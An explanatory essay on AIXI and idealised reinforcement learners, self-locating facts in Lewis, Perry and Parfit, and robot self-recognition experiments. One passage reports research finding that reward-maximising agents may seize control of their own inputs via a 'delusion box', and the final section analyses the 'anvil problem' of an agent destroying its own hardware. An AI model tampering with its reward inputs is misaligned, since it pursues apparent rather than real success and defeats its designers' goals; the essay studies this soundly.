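# Can an agent learn facts about its own identity and embodiment from observation?

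## What is an idealised learning agent, and what is a self-locating fact?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error, with a number called the reward as its only measure of success. Some theorists in the field work on idealised agents, which have unlimited memory and computing time. Nobody can build such an agent, but theorists study them to distinguish what a learner misses because it lacks memory or computing time from what no amount of experience could teach it.

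Some facts about an agent are harder for it to learn than others. A robot can find out that an arm is its own by trying to move it. But suppose engineers copied the robot last night, including its memories, and both robots start up this morning in identical rooms. Whether a given robot is the original is a different kind of question, and that robot may have no way to answer it. The mathematics of idealised agents and the philosophy of the word "I" developed separately, and this problem needs ideas from both.

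### The agent loop

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard setting, which is a loop. At each time step, the agent chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a real number. The agent learns about the world only through percepts and affects it only through actions.

The exact definitions here follow *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The action at step $t$ is $a_t$, and the percept is $e_t$. The *history* before step $t$ is the record $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action.

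The definition of an environment is much broader here than in textbook reinforcement learning, which mostly assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and whose algorithms typically rely on visiting every situation many times. In the general setting, the next percept may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago, and there may be traps from which no action leads back. This matters for an agent with a body, because it might break that body and have no way to repair it.

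To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The *value* of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is the reward that the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away for almost nothing. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front only rescales the total, so that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value does too. (Leike and Hutter allow other discounting schemes; this is the simplest.)

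They also let an environment's probabilities add up to less than one. The missing part is the chance that no further percept comes, which can be read as the chance that the agent dies. They allow this for technical convenience, and their theorems don't depend on that reading.

### AIXI

An agent that already knew the true environment would have nothing to learn. It would only have to work out which policy has the highest value there, a task Leike calls planning. This agent is called AIμ, where μ is the true environment. Acting well when μ is unknown is harder, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as the ideal solution. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI combines decision theory, which covers choice when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies the probabilities when they are not.

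AIXI starts from a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The term $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with four times the weight of one that needs 12 bits.

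Experience then changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After a history $h$, the weight of $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu(h) = 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

so environments that gave high probability to what actually happened gain on those that did not. Suppose that the 10-bit environment gives a lamp an even chance of lighting whenever the agent presses a button, and that in the 12-bit environment the lamp always lights. The agent presses and the lamp lights. The odds fall from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. After a third success the more complex environment is ahead, and after ten it leads by 256 to 1. If the two environments had given the same probability to every percept, the odds would have stayed at 4 to 1 for ever, whatever the agent did.

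AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write it out for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and does not discount:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The innermost sum covers every program $q$ that outputs exactly these observations and rewards when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The bracket is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the last step, averaging over what the agent might perceive and choosing the best action at each step.

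No machine can run AIXI. Leike proved that no computation converges on its exact policy in the limit, although some converge on policies arbitrarily close to optimal. AIXI is a theoretical standard, and its status as one is disputed. Hutter presented it as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but Leike and Hutter later concluded that its behaviour depends heavily on the choice of the universal computer $U$, which determines which programs count as short.

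### What AIXI is sure to learn, and what it is not

If the true environment is in the mixture, AIXI's predictions of its own percepts become perfect in the limit, and it makes few errors in total along the way. This is the main positive result, which Leike and Hutter cite from Hutter's 2005 book. It applies to the history the agent actually has, so AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may never learn what other actions would have led to.

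Convergence is uneven even along the actual history. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* notes that the predictor underlying AIXI converges fast in total but can still predict poorly at steps whose position in the sequence has a simple description.

Leike and Hutter show how bad ignorance of untried actions can be with a construction they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as sitting still, they define an environment called Hell. It behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent sits still, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. They then build a new mixture that weights Hell against the ordinary mixture by 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. While the agent sits still, Hell and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to every percept, so the odds between them never change. With $\varepsilon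 = 0.01$, the agent remains about 99% confident that getting up would end all reward. Getting up can therefore be worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent keeps sitting as long as the expected value of sitting still under the ordinary mixture is above 0.01. It predicts every percept as well as before, but never learns what getting up would actually do.

The prior is artificial and was designed to cause problems. But it is still a legitimate universal prior, with a positive weight on every computable environment, so no theorem can establish that AIXI explores enough under all such priors. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. An agent of this kind may therefore remain ignorant of a fact that one experiment would settle, because it never judges the experiment worthwhile.

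### Outside the world or inside it

The loop also assumes that the agent and the environment are separate, and that only actions and percepts pass between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. The usual comparison is with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think that the game is running his mind.

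Demski and Garrabrant call the player Alexei. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Agents like this are *Cartesian agents*. AIXI is one by construction. Every environment in its mixture is computable but AIXI is not, so none of those environments can contain AIXI.

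A Cartesian agent can still learn about a body, just as Alexei learns how high his character jumps. But he cannot represent that the character's death would be his own. In the game, the death is an event on the screen, and he is still there to watch the screen afterwards.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded agent*, meaning that her thinking is a physical process in that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself or come to harm. She also has no clean boundary with fixed inputs and outputs. Her world may be large enough to contain a second Emmy with the same program and experiences. In that case, it is not obvious which signals are hers, or whether her decision moves one robot or two. Any agent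 that could be built would be in Emmy's position. Theorists have proposed several embedded agents related to AIXI, but the mathematics is cleanest for Alexei.

### Two gods and a messy shopper

Copies raise a difficulty unrelated to computing power. Someone could know a complete description of the world, written without the words "I", "here" and "now", and still not know which person in it they are.

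A *self-locating fact* is a fact about who, where or when one is. David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) makes the case for such facts with a story about two gods. They inhabit the same possible world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. By "proposition" Lewis means a set of possible worlds, and to learn a proposition is to rule out the worlds where it is false. If a god discovered that he was the one who throws manna, he would learn something new without ruling out any world, since both gods live in this one. Lewis analyses this kind of knowledge as ascribing a property to oneself, here the property of living on the tallest mountain.

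The same applies to time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all through one night in February 1978 but wonders, at 3:49, what time it is.

Adding more possible worlds does not seem to remove the gods' ignorance. Suppose there is another world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places. One might then say that the gods do lack a proposition, because neither knows which of the two worlds is actual. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument and lets the god know that he is not in it. The god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on.

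A god with ordinary eyes could look down and see what he was throwing. Lewis suggests that the gods in his story may see every part of their world equally well and so have no viewpoint to recognise as their own. Learners are different because each has its own stream of percepts, and percepts often settle self-locating facts. In Lewis's other example, taken from the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and reads his own biography without recognising himself. He can still work out who he is if he learns from the books that exactly one person in the world is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, on the sixth floor. He could not work it out this way if someone else were seeing the same thing.

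In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry argues that some actions can't be explained without self-locating beliefs. He describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Then he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" does not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which is itself a self-locating belief. A fuller description has the same problem. If he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he still has to believe that he is that philosopher. And if he has forgotten that he shaved that morning, the description does not even fit him, although his belief that he is making a mess is true.

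Perry's conclusion differs from Lewis's. He keeps ordinary propositions as the things people believe and separates them from the *state* a believer is in. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will look into his own cart, though each has a belief about a different person. Perry therefore explains action by the believer's state rather than by the proposition believed.

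Not everyone accepts that self-locating facts are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. According to *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, Perry has refuted that charge. Perry (2022) defends the existence of essential indexicals again in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* Other sceptics hold that the puzzles about "I" are cases of a more general puzzle about believing something under one name and not under another. They may be right about the theory of belief, but a hiker with a perfect map is still lost if he doesn't know where he is on it.

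### The teletransporter

Lingens's method fails when two people are in the same perceptual situation. The best-known example of how this could happen is a story in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The narrator steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record reaches Mars by radio in three minutes, and a machine there builds an identical body out of new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit calls this simple teletransportation. Some readers regard it as the fastest way to travel, while others think that the man on Earth has died and a replica has taken his place.

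Years later the narrator presses the button again and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records the traveller without destroying him, and that within the hour he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then a doctor takes him aside. The new scanner damages hearts. The man on Mars will be healthy, but the man on Earth has a few days to live. In this version, the Branch-Line Case, the two lives overlap. Parfit finds it clear that the replica is someone else: "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing." (He goes on to argue that the dying man's prospect is nevertheless about as good as ordinary survival.)

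Parfit separates two senses of "the same". Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, or *qualitatively* identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is *numerically* identical with the ball that was white. The replica is qualitatively identical with the traveller, and the two camps dispute whether they are also numerically identical.

Ordinary intuitions are less uniform than Parfit's remark suggests. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri gave a hundred Americans a story about a man named Derek. In one version, he teleports to his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars at the same moment. Of the people who read that version, 70% chose the description in which Derek hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets when asked where he was. The house on Earth is empty in this story, so it is not the Branch-Line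 Case. A survey also can only show how people use the word "same". Still, the results make it hard to claim that everybody already accepts that a person can be in only one place at a time.

The teletransporter story runs together questions that an agent would have to settle in quite different ways, if it could settle them at all.

*Which body is mine?* is a question about which part of the world moves when I act and which part my percepts come from. The man on Earth can answer it by pinching a body and noticing whether he feels it. For a learning agent, the question is how its percepts depend on its actions. The environments in AIXI's mixture differ in this dependence, so the agent's experience is direct evidence about the answer.

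*Which of several copies am I?* is a self-locating question. Suppose the cubicles on Earth and Mars look alike, and both men have just opened their eyes after the button was pressed. Each knows the whole story, including that there are now two of them with the same memories and the same view. No further fact about the world as a whole would help either man work out which one he is. Each needs a percept that his double does not share, such as a glimpse of a red landscape through the door.

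The question *Will the one who wakes be me?* comes up earlier, before the traveller presses the button. He knows which body is his and that he is on Earth. He may also know what the machine will do to each of his cells and everything that the man on Mars will remember. He is still unsure whether to count that man's future as his own. AIXI's formula adds up rewards along a single history, but after the new scanner runs, two histories continue the same past. Someone has to decide whose rewards to include before the formula can be used to choose whether to press the button.

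## Which facts about itself can an agent settle by experiment?

An experiment can answer a question only if the possible answers lead to different percepts. To sort facts about an agent by this criterion, we can write two rival hypotheses, such as "the left arm is mine" and "the right arm is mine", as separate environments and compare them.

Competing hypotheses about an agent's identity or body often predict different observations. An agent unsure which of two arms is its own can issue a command to lift and see whether the left or right side of the camera picture changes. It can also test the length of the arm, whether a joint is loose, and the position of the camera. Some self-locating facts can be tested too, such as which planet a man has woken on, if he can open the door of his cubicle. To settle such a fact, an agent has to reach a situation where the hypotheses predict different observations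 and see which occurs.

Sometimes the environments differ only in whether the agent will sense anything at all. Wyeth and Hutter represent the possibility that it won't by leaving a gap in the probabilities. Suppose a lever either switches the agent off for good or does nothing. If the agent pulls it and still sees the room, it learns that the lever is harmless, but if the lever switches it off, it receives no further percept from which to learn that.

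The two environments may also give every percept the same probability whatever the agent does, in which case no experiment can tell them apart. For example, it seems that no experiment could settle whether the man who wakes on Mars is the traveller or a replacement, or which robot is the original if both wake in identical rooms and nothing either could do would reveal a difference.

Whether an agent can settle a fact about itself by experiment depends on its senses and actions. A robot without a camera may have no way to find out what colour it is, but with a camera and a mirror it can look. An agent may also never learn a fact that it could learn, as Leike and Hutter showed with their dogmatic prior.

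### Finding a body by moving it

The clearest example of a question an agent can settle by experiment is which body is its own. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) distinguishes two strategies that roboticists have used. One treats whatever is always in view as the body. This is easy to compute, but it can mistake a lamp bolted to the workbench for part of the body and miss an arm that swings out of view. The other strategy looks for whatever moves when the robot moves. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020) describes a robot that uses the second strategy. It recognises itself without relying on its appearance, by accumulating evidence that its own actions produce the effects it sees.

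An agent testing which objects respond to its commands should choose those commands at random. If it alternates between left and right, a pendulum that happens to swing in time will match every command. If it imitates a person across the room, the person's arm will match its commands because the agent is copying the arm. Commands chosen by coin toss have no such link with anything else in the room, so an object that keeps matching them is probably responding to them.

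The agent must also avoid a mistake that *Universal AI as Imitation* describes as updating on self-generated actions as though they were evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the agent issues the command "left", it can learn which object it controls only from what happens afterward. AIXI's update avoids this mistake because an environment gives the probability of percepts conditional on the actions taken.

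Suppose an agent's camera shows two objects, A and B, and the agent is sure that it drives exactly one of them. On each trial it sends "left" or "right" at random. The object it drives moves in the commanded direction with probability 0.95, since motors sometimes slip. The other object moves left or right independently of the command, so it matches with probability 0.5. After ten commands, A has matched ten times and B five times.

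If A is the driven object, A's ten matches had probability 0.95 each, and each of B's ten movements had probability 0.5. If B is the driven object, A's ten matches were coin tosses, while B matched five times at 0.95 and failed five times at 0.05. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{0.95^{10}\times 0.5^{10}}{0.5^{10}\times 0.95^{5}\times 0.05^{5}}=\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{5}=19^{5}=2{,}476{,}099$$

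Each of the five commands that B failed to match multiplied the odds that A is the driven object by 19, so together they raised the odds by a factor of about 2.5 million. The commands that both objects matched left the odds unchanged, because that result was equally probable under both hypotheses.

This run was slightly lucky, because a driven object misses one command in twenty on average. When A misses and B matches, the odds favoring A fall by a factor of 19. Allowing for such misses, the odds typically rise by a factor of about 3.8 per command, or roughly 570,000 over ten commands.

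The agent may be less sure that the camera shows its body at all. If it controls neither object, A's perfect score was luck, and the comparison is between $0.95^{10}$ and $0.5^{10}$, which favours A by only 613 to 1. An agent that initially thought it a hundred times likelier that the camera showed someone else's workshop would end at about 6 to 1 in favour of A, and should probably send more commands.

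The method finds whatever follows the agent's commands, which is not always its body. A cursor on a screen, a remote-controlled crane and the agent's reflection all follow commands too. Other percepts can separate these cases. Striking the crane sets off no touch sensor in the agent, and Parfit's man on Earth feels a pinch in only one of the two bodies. But for a Cartesian agent, having a body may consist only of such patterns in its actions and percepts. AIXI's mixture contains no special variable for "my body", only environments in which one part depends closely on the agent's actions and sends back pain or damage signals.

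### Robots that learn which body they have

Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, ran a calculation very similar to the two-object one on Nico, a humanoid torso with the proportions of a one-year-old child. Nico's arm moved to a random position roughly every five seconds, and a program compared three models for each object in view. In the "inanimate" model, any apparent movement comes from sensor noise or from someone dropping the object. In the "self" model, movement depends on whether Nico's motors are running. In the "animate other" model, it depends on someone else's motors, and the program has to guess when they run. The program multiplied the probabilities of successive observations under each model.

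The program also had to learn the probabilities, and it started with all of them at 0.5. After Nico had watched its arm for four minutes while students walked past in the hall, the program estimated that the arm appeared to move 73% of the time when the motors ran and 11% of the time when they did not, and that an inanimate object appeared to move 2% of the time. The arm's figures are far from the 100% and 0% that a perfect tracker would give, partly because the arm kept leaving the picture or merging with other shapes. Even so, one observation of movement while the motors run favours "self" over "inanimate" by 0.73 to 0.02, or about 36 to 1.

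Gold and Scassellati then put Nico in front of a mirror and repeated the whole procedure twenty times. The program consistently labelled the reflection "self" after one complete arm movement. It labelled people "animate other", even though the experimenter who sat for the test made movements as varied as checking his watch and juggling. Labelling the reflection "self" is correct only if the word means whatever Nico's motors control, rather than the robot's body.

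Nico's program identified something as its own but learned nothing about its shape. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) describes robots that learned their shape as well. The robots were small arms with four joints, each able to turn through 180 degrees. An ordinary camera a metre away photographed the arm in positions nine degrees apart. The computer stored each picture, 100 by 100 pixels, with the four joint angles. Of 12,000 such pairs, the researchers used 10,000 for training and validation and 2,000 for testing.

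A neural network learned from these pairs to predict, from the joint angles, whether the arm occupies a given point in space and whether the camera can see it there. It trained without a drawing of the robot or measurements of where any point of the arm was. Its predictions for many points combine into a silhouette, and training reduced the difference between that silhouette and the one in the picture. On the test pictures, its errors were smaller than those of a simple method that took the stored picture with the most similar joint angles. With the trained model, the robot could follow a spiral in the air and plan a path around obstacles whose positions it was given.

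Hu and colleagues then replaced one link with a bent one to imitate damage from overload. The silhouettes that the network predicted no longer matched the pictures, which revealed the damage. Retraining on pictures of the bent arm made the predictions match again. The robot could learn from its percepts that its own arm was bent, because a straight arm and a bent one look different at the same joint angles.

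But the researchers had already settled which body was the robot's. The arm was the only thing that moved in front of a plain background, and a colour filter cut it out of each picture. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, shares the picture with a second body. It receives its joint angles, the direction it is facing and the outlines of both bodies, but it is not told which outline is its own or what it looks like.

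Chen and colleagues trained a network to match each set of joint angles with the picture taken at the same time, out of a batch of pictures from different times. The joint angles should fit one of the two outlines in that picture. They will rarely fit an outline in the others, because the robot's pose has usually changed between pictures. The network can do the matching well only by relying on the outline that changes with the joint angles, which is the robot's own.

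The second body was a person in 25,667 real pictures and another robot of the same build in 9,000 simulated ones. The network picked the right body in 99.69% of the test pictures with a person and 99.50% of those with a second robot, all of which were held back from training. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, received the images and joint angles without training for the task and scored between 43% and 63%. Guessing gives 50%.

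The test with the second robot is the more important one here. A network that sees a robot beside a person could succeed by learning what robots look like, whereas two robots of the same build give it only the poses to go by. This test took place only in simulation, however, and the researchers made each picture by pairing outlines at random from two separate pools. The two robots' poses were therefore unrelated. Had the second robot copied every pose of the first, the two outlines would have been alike and the network would have had to guess. (It could not have used the robots' positions either, because the researchers deliberately removed position and size from the outlines.)

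Mistaking another body for its own also makes what the agent learns about its body less accurate. Chen and colleagues used the outlines chosen by the network to train a model of the robot's shape, much as Hu and colleagues had done. The overlap between predicted and true outlines was 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1, as good as with perfect labels. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in 10% of the training pictures, the overlap fell to 0.867 and the model began to show a ghostly second body. When they swapped the bodies in half of the pictures, the overlap was 0.107.

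### Why some odds never move

A second robot that copies every pose is still a weak kind of double, since the two robots stand in different places and could compare what they see from there. Suppose instead that no such difference exists. Two hypotheses about the agent, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, give every percept the same probability after every history and every action:

$$\nu_1(e\mid h,a)=\nu_2(e\mid h,a)\quad\text{for all } h, a, e$$

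Let their prior weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$. The probability of a whole sequence of percepts is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one given what came before. By Bayes' rule, then, the odds after $t$ steps are

$$\frac{w_1(h)}{w_2(h)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\nu_1(e_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)}{\nu_2(e_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the record up to and including step $k-1$. Every fraction in the product equals 1. The posterior odds equal the prior odds after any history that can occur, for ever.

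The policy does not appear in the formula, so an agent that designs more ingenious experiments does no better than one that sits still. Including the probabilities of the agent's own actions would not change the result. Those probabilities depend on the history but not on which hypothesis is true, so they multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor and cancel.

The converse also holds. If the two hypotheses give different probabilities to some percept after a history that can occur, a policy with a chance of reaching that history can take the relevant action, and some possible result will shift the odds. The sorting therefore covers every case. Either some policy could produce evidence, even if only that the agent is still there after pulling the lever, or no policy could.

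Even a tiny difference in what the robots observe can therefore be enough for each to learn which one it is. Suppose the original woke in a room where a lamp is on at half of all time steps, chosen at random, and its copy woke in a room where the lamp is on at 51% of them. Each robot would need about 15,000 looks, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right answer, and with more looks it could reach any odds. If both lamps were on half the time, no number of looks would help.

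The condition can hold even when the two robots see different things, because it concerns only the probabilities of what they see. If a lamp in each room has an even chance of being lit at noon, one robot may see its lamp lit while the other sees its lamp dark. The first can then truly say "I am the one who saw the lamp lit", and the second "I am the one who saw it dark". Neither is closer to knowing whether it is the original, because a lit lamp was equally likely in both rooms.

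### Original or copy, moved or replaced

In practice, a copy would nearly always differ detectably from its original. The original's gears are worn, its clock may be a few seconds off, and its serial number is lower. To make it impossible for a robot to find out by experiment whether it is the original or the copy, the engineers would have to make the bodies and rooms match in every respect that either robot could ever check. If they then painted a number on one robot's foot, a robot that could see its feet could settle the question.

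*The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models this situation mathematically. Agents run in *slots*, which can be pictured as robot bodies, and the environment may copy an agent from one slot to others or delete it. The environment's record of events lists which slot was copied to which, but an agent's record holds only its own actions and observations. If those observations depend on the slot, the agent can learn something about where it is running. Otherwise, the proof applies and the agent's odds stay fixed.

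It is harder for an agent to test whether it was moved or was destroyed and replaced, because a mark such as paint would not distinguish the two hypotheses. Under both, Parfit's first scanner did exactly the same thing to every cell, and the man on Mars has the same memories and will see the same things. A serial number could show that his atoms are new, but they are new under both hypotheses.

In the slides for his conference talk, Orseau describes location and movement from the agent's point of view. A location is the set of observations that the agent can reach by moving, movement is a gradual change in its observations, and teleportation is a sudden one. He then asks whether ordinary movement might be like classical teleportation, and whether we could ever know. The proof shows that an agent with only its percepts could not know. One hypothesis is that something destroys the agent and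 rebuilds it, memory included, between every two time steps. Another is that the agent persists. Both give every percept the same probability, so having walked across a room is no evidence against the first.

The traveller can't find out by pressing the button whether the machine moves him or destroys and replaces him, although the two hypotheses seem to predict different experiences. If the machine moves him he will see Mars, and if it destroys him he will see nothing. That would make the question like the one about the lever, with the end of all sensing as the decisive evidence, but no one can use this evidence. The man who wakes on Mars has a record that runs from his childhood through the green button to the red landscape, and he has it on both hypotheses. He can't argue "I see Mars, so I was moved", because a replica would see Mars too. And if the machine did replace the traveller, the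 man who entered the cubicle is not there to notice that he sees nothing.

What is left of the objection is a disagreement about whether there is anything to be right or wrong about. On one view, "I shall see Mars" and "someone with my memories will see Mars and call himself me" are two descriptions of one event, and choosing between them is choosing how to use a word. On another view they are different claims about whose experience it will be, and one of them is true even if nothing could ever show which. The proof doesn't decide between these views. It shows that the second view commits its holder to a fact about which his opinion will never have better grounds than it had before his first trip. (Many trips can still change what an agent predicts, which is a separate matter.)

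### What AIXI makes of the difference

AIXI cannot represent the difference between the hypotheses in each of these pairs, because two hypotheses that give the same probabilities everywhere are a single environment in its mixture. It therefore has no belief about whether it was moved or replaced.

The difference reappears if we compare programs instead of environments. One program might simulate the whole teleporter and label the man on Mars "same person", while a longer program runs the same simulation and labels him "new person". If neither label affects the output, both programs contribute to the weight of the same environment, and the odds between them favour the shorter one and never change. Simplicity would then be the only reason to believe the shorter program's label, and a different choice of universal computer could make the other program shorter. AIXI also uses simplicity to choose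 between theories in other cases, but there evidence can overturn the initial preference, as it did with the lamp that always lights.

AIXI also loses nothing by lacking an opinion. The reward is part of the percept, so two hypotheses that agree about percepts agree about rewards, and every policy has the same value under both. If $p$ is the probability of the first hypothesis, the expected value of a policy $\pi$ is

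$$p\,V^{\pi}_{\nu_1}+(1-p)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu_2}=V^{\pi}_{\nu_1}$$

whatever $p$ may be. No value of $p$ would change which policy is best.

AIXI is also indifferent to some facts that it could discover. Suppose the engineers leave a sealed envelope in each robot's room, with "original" written inside one and "copy" inside the other. The hypotheses now differ in one percept, and a robot can find out which it is by opening the envelope. If nothing else in the rooms differs and opening the envelope slightly reduces its reward, AIXI leaves it shut, because knowing the answer would not help it get more reward.

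The same feature causes a better-known problem with reward-maximising agents. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents modelled on AIXI that can alter their own inputs through a device called the delusion box. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) summarises one result of this work, that some kinds of advanced agents will maximise their rewards by taking direct control of their inputs. An agent that values only percepts has no reason to prefer a real success to an input that looks exactly like one, or to care whether it is really the original.

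Most people care about such things, because their values concern the world as well as their experience of it. A man who learns that he may be a replica could worry about whether the woman in his memories married him or somebody else, even if she will never treat him any differently. Designers can give an agent similar values. Suppose a robot's goal is for the original steel to end up in a museum. Whether its own body belongs there depends on whether that body is the original, so the answer matters to the robot even if no observation will ever bear on it, in which case the robot has to choose using the odds it started with.

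The hypotheses that an agent was "moved" and that it was "replaced" agree on the position of every atom, so an agent that cares only about where things are will value the two outcomes equally. The difference can matter to an agent only if its values include its own survival, and then its designers have to say what counts as surviving.

### Was a body burned on the pad?

Questions about what the machine physically did are easy to confuse with these. One example is whether the teleporter burned the body that stood on the pad or opened a passage through space and let the traveller walk through. The answer doesn't depend on who is asking. A camera or a smoke detector in the cubicle can register the fire, and the man on Mars can telephone Earth and ask. Whether a body burned on the pad is an ordinary fact about the world, and an agent with access to the recording can settle it in the same way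 as the length of its arm.

Evidence about the fire may still change someone's belief about whether he was replaced, which looks like a counterexample to the proof. Suppose a traveller on Mars is unsure what kind of machine he used. He thinks he was probably replaced if it burned his body and built another, but probably wasn't if he walked through a passage. He then watches a recording that shows the fire beyond doubt, which may make him more confident that he was replaced.

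| Hypothesis | Before the recording | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The body burned, and he was replaced | 30% | 60% |
| The body burned, and he was moved | 20% | 40% |
| No body burned, and he was moved | 45% | 0% |
| No body burned, and he was replaced | 5% | 0% |

The traveller's probability of having been replaced has risen from 35% to 60%. But any given percept is as likely under the hypothesis in the first row as under the one in the second, so the recording left the odds between them at 3 to 2. The recording ruled out the passage, and the rest of the change came from his view, held before he watched anything, that burning usually means replacement.

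Another traveller might think that the fire is irrelevant to who he is, and give "replaced" a probability of 10% whether or not a body burned. He watches the same recording, agrees about everything it shows, and still gives "replaced" 10%. Neither traveller has made a mistake in updating, and footage from a second camera would not bring their probabilities closer together.

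## Can an agent destroy its own body without foreseeing it?

A robot that has mistaken a crane for its arm can send another command and look again, but not if the experiment destroys the computer it runs on. Critics of AIXI argue that it would be prone to this kind of accident because it could learn a great deal about the computer it runs on without ever learning that its own thinking depends on that computer.

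The *Anvil Problem* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, traces the standard example to a comment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in March 2008. He claimed that AIXI and AIXItl, a computable variant that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$, would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The "heads" are the machines that run the agents.

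### The argument, premise by premise

1. Every hypothesis that AIXI considers is a program that takes in actions and returns percepts.
2. The actions come from AIXI's formula, which stands outside all these programs. In none of them is AIXI's own computation the work of a machine in the world.
3. Anyone who built such an agent would have to run it on a machine in the world, and an anvil can crush that machine.
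4. AIXI therefore cannot foresee that crushing the machine would stop it from choosing. It treats the machine as one more object in the room.
5. If it expects more reward from dropping an anvil on that object than from leaving it alone, it drops the anvil.

The first premise is true by definition. The second holds because AIXI plans by assuming that it will pick the best action at each later step, whatever has happened to any machine in between. AIXItl is computable but has the same problem. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, notes that AIXItl needs roughly $t\cdot 2^l$ steps to make a choice, so it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses.

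The third premise needs a small correction because nobody can build AIXI. The argument has to be about approximations like AIXItl, or about AIXI running on an imaginary, infinitely fast computer.

Yudkowsky's wording is stronger than these premises allow. AIXI values information only as a means to reward, so it does nothing "just to see what happens". Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior produces a version of AIXI that never moves, so it would never lift an anvil. The premises show at most that AIXI *may* crush its own machine, and whether it would do so depends on what it expects to happen next.

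### Why AIXI might expect to go on seeing

In forum discussions, critics of AIXI have answered that question with an argument about the agent's simplest hypotheses. Imagine a robot whose camera feeds a processor in a steel box, with a cable running from the box to the motors. A short program computes the physics of the whole room, including the inside of the box. To serve as a hypothesis about AIXI's percepts, the program also needs code that returns the camera's signals as percepts and code that puts AIXI's chosen action into the simulated room. A simple way to put the action in is to overwrite the voltage on the motor cable at every step, whatever the physics would have put there.

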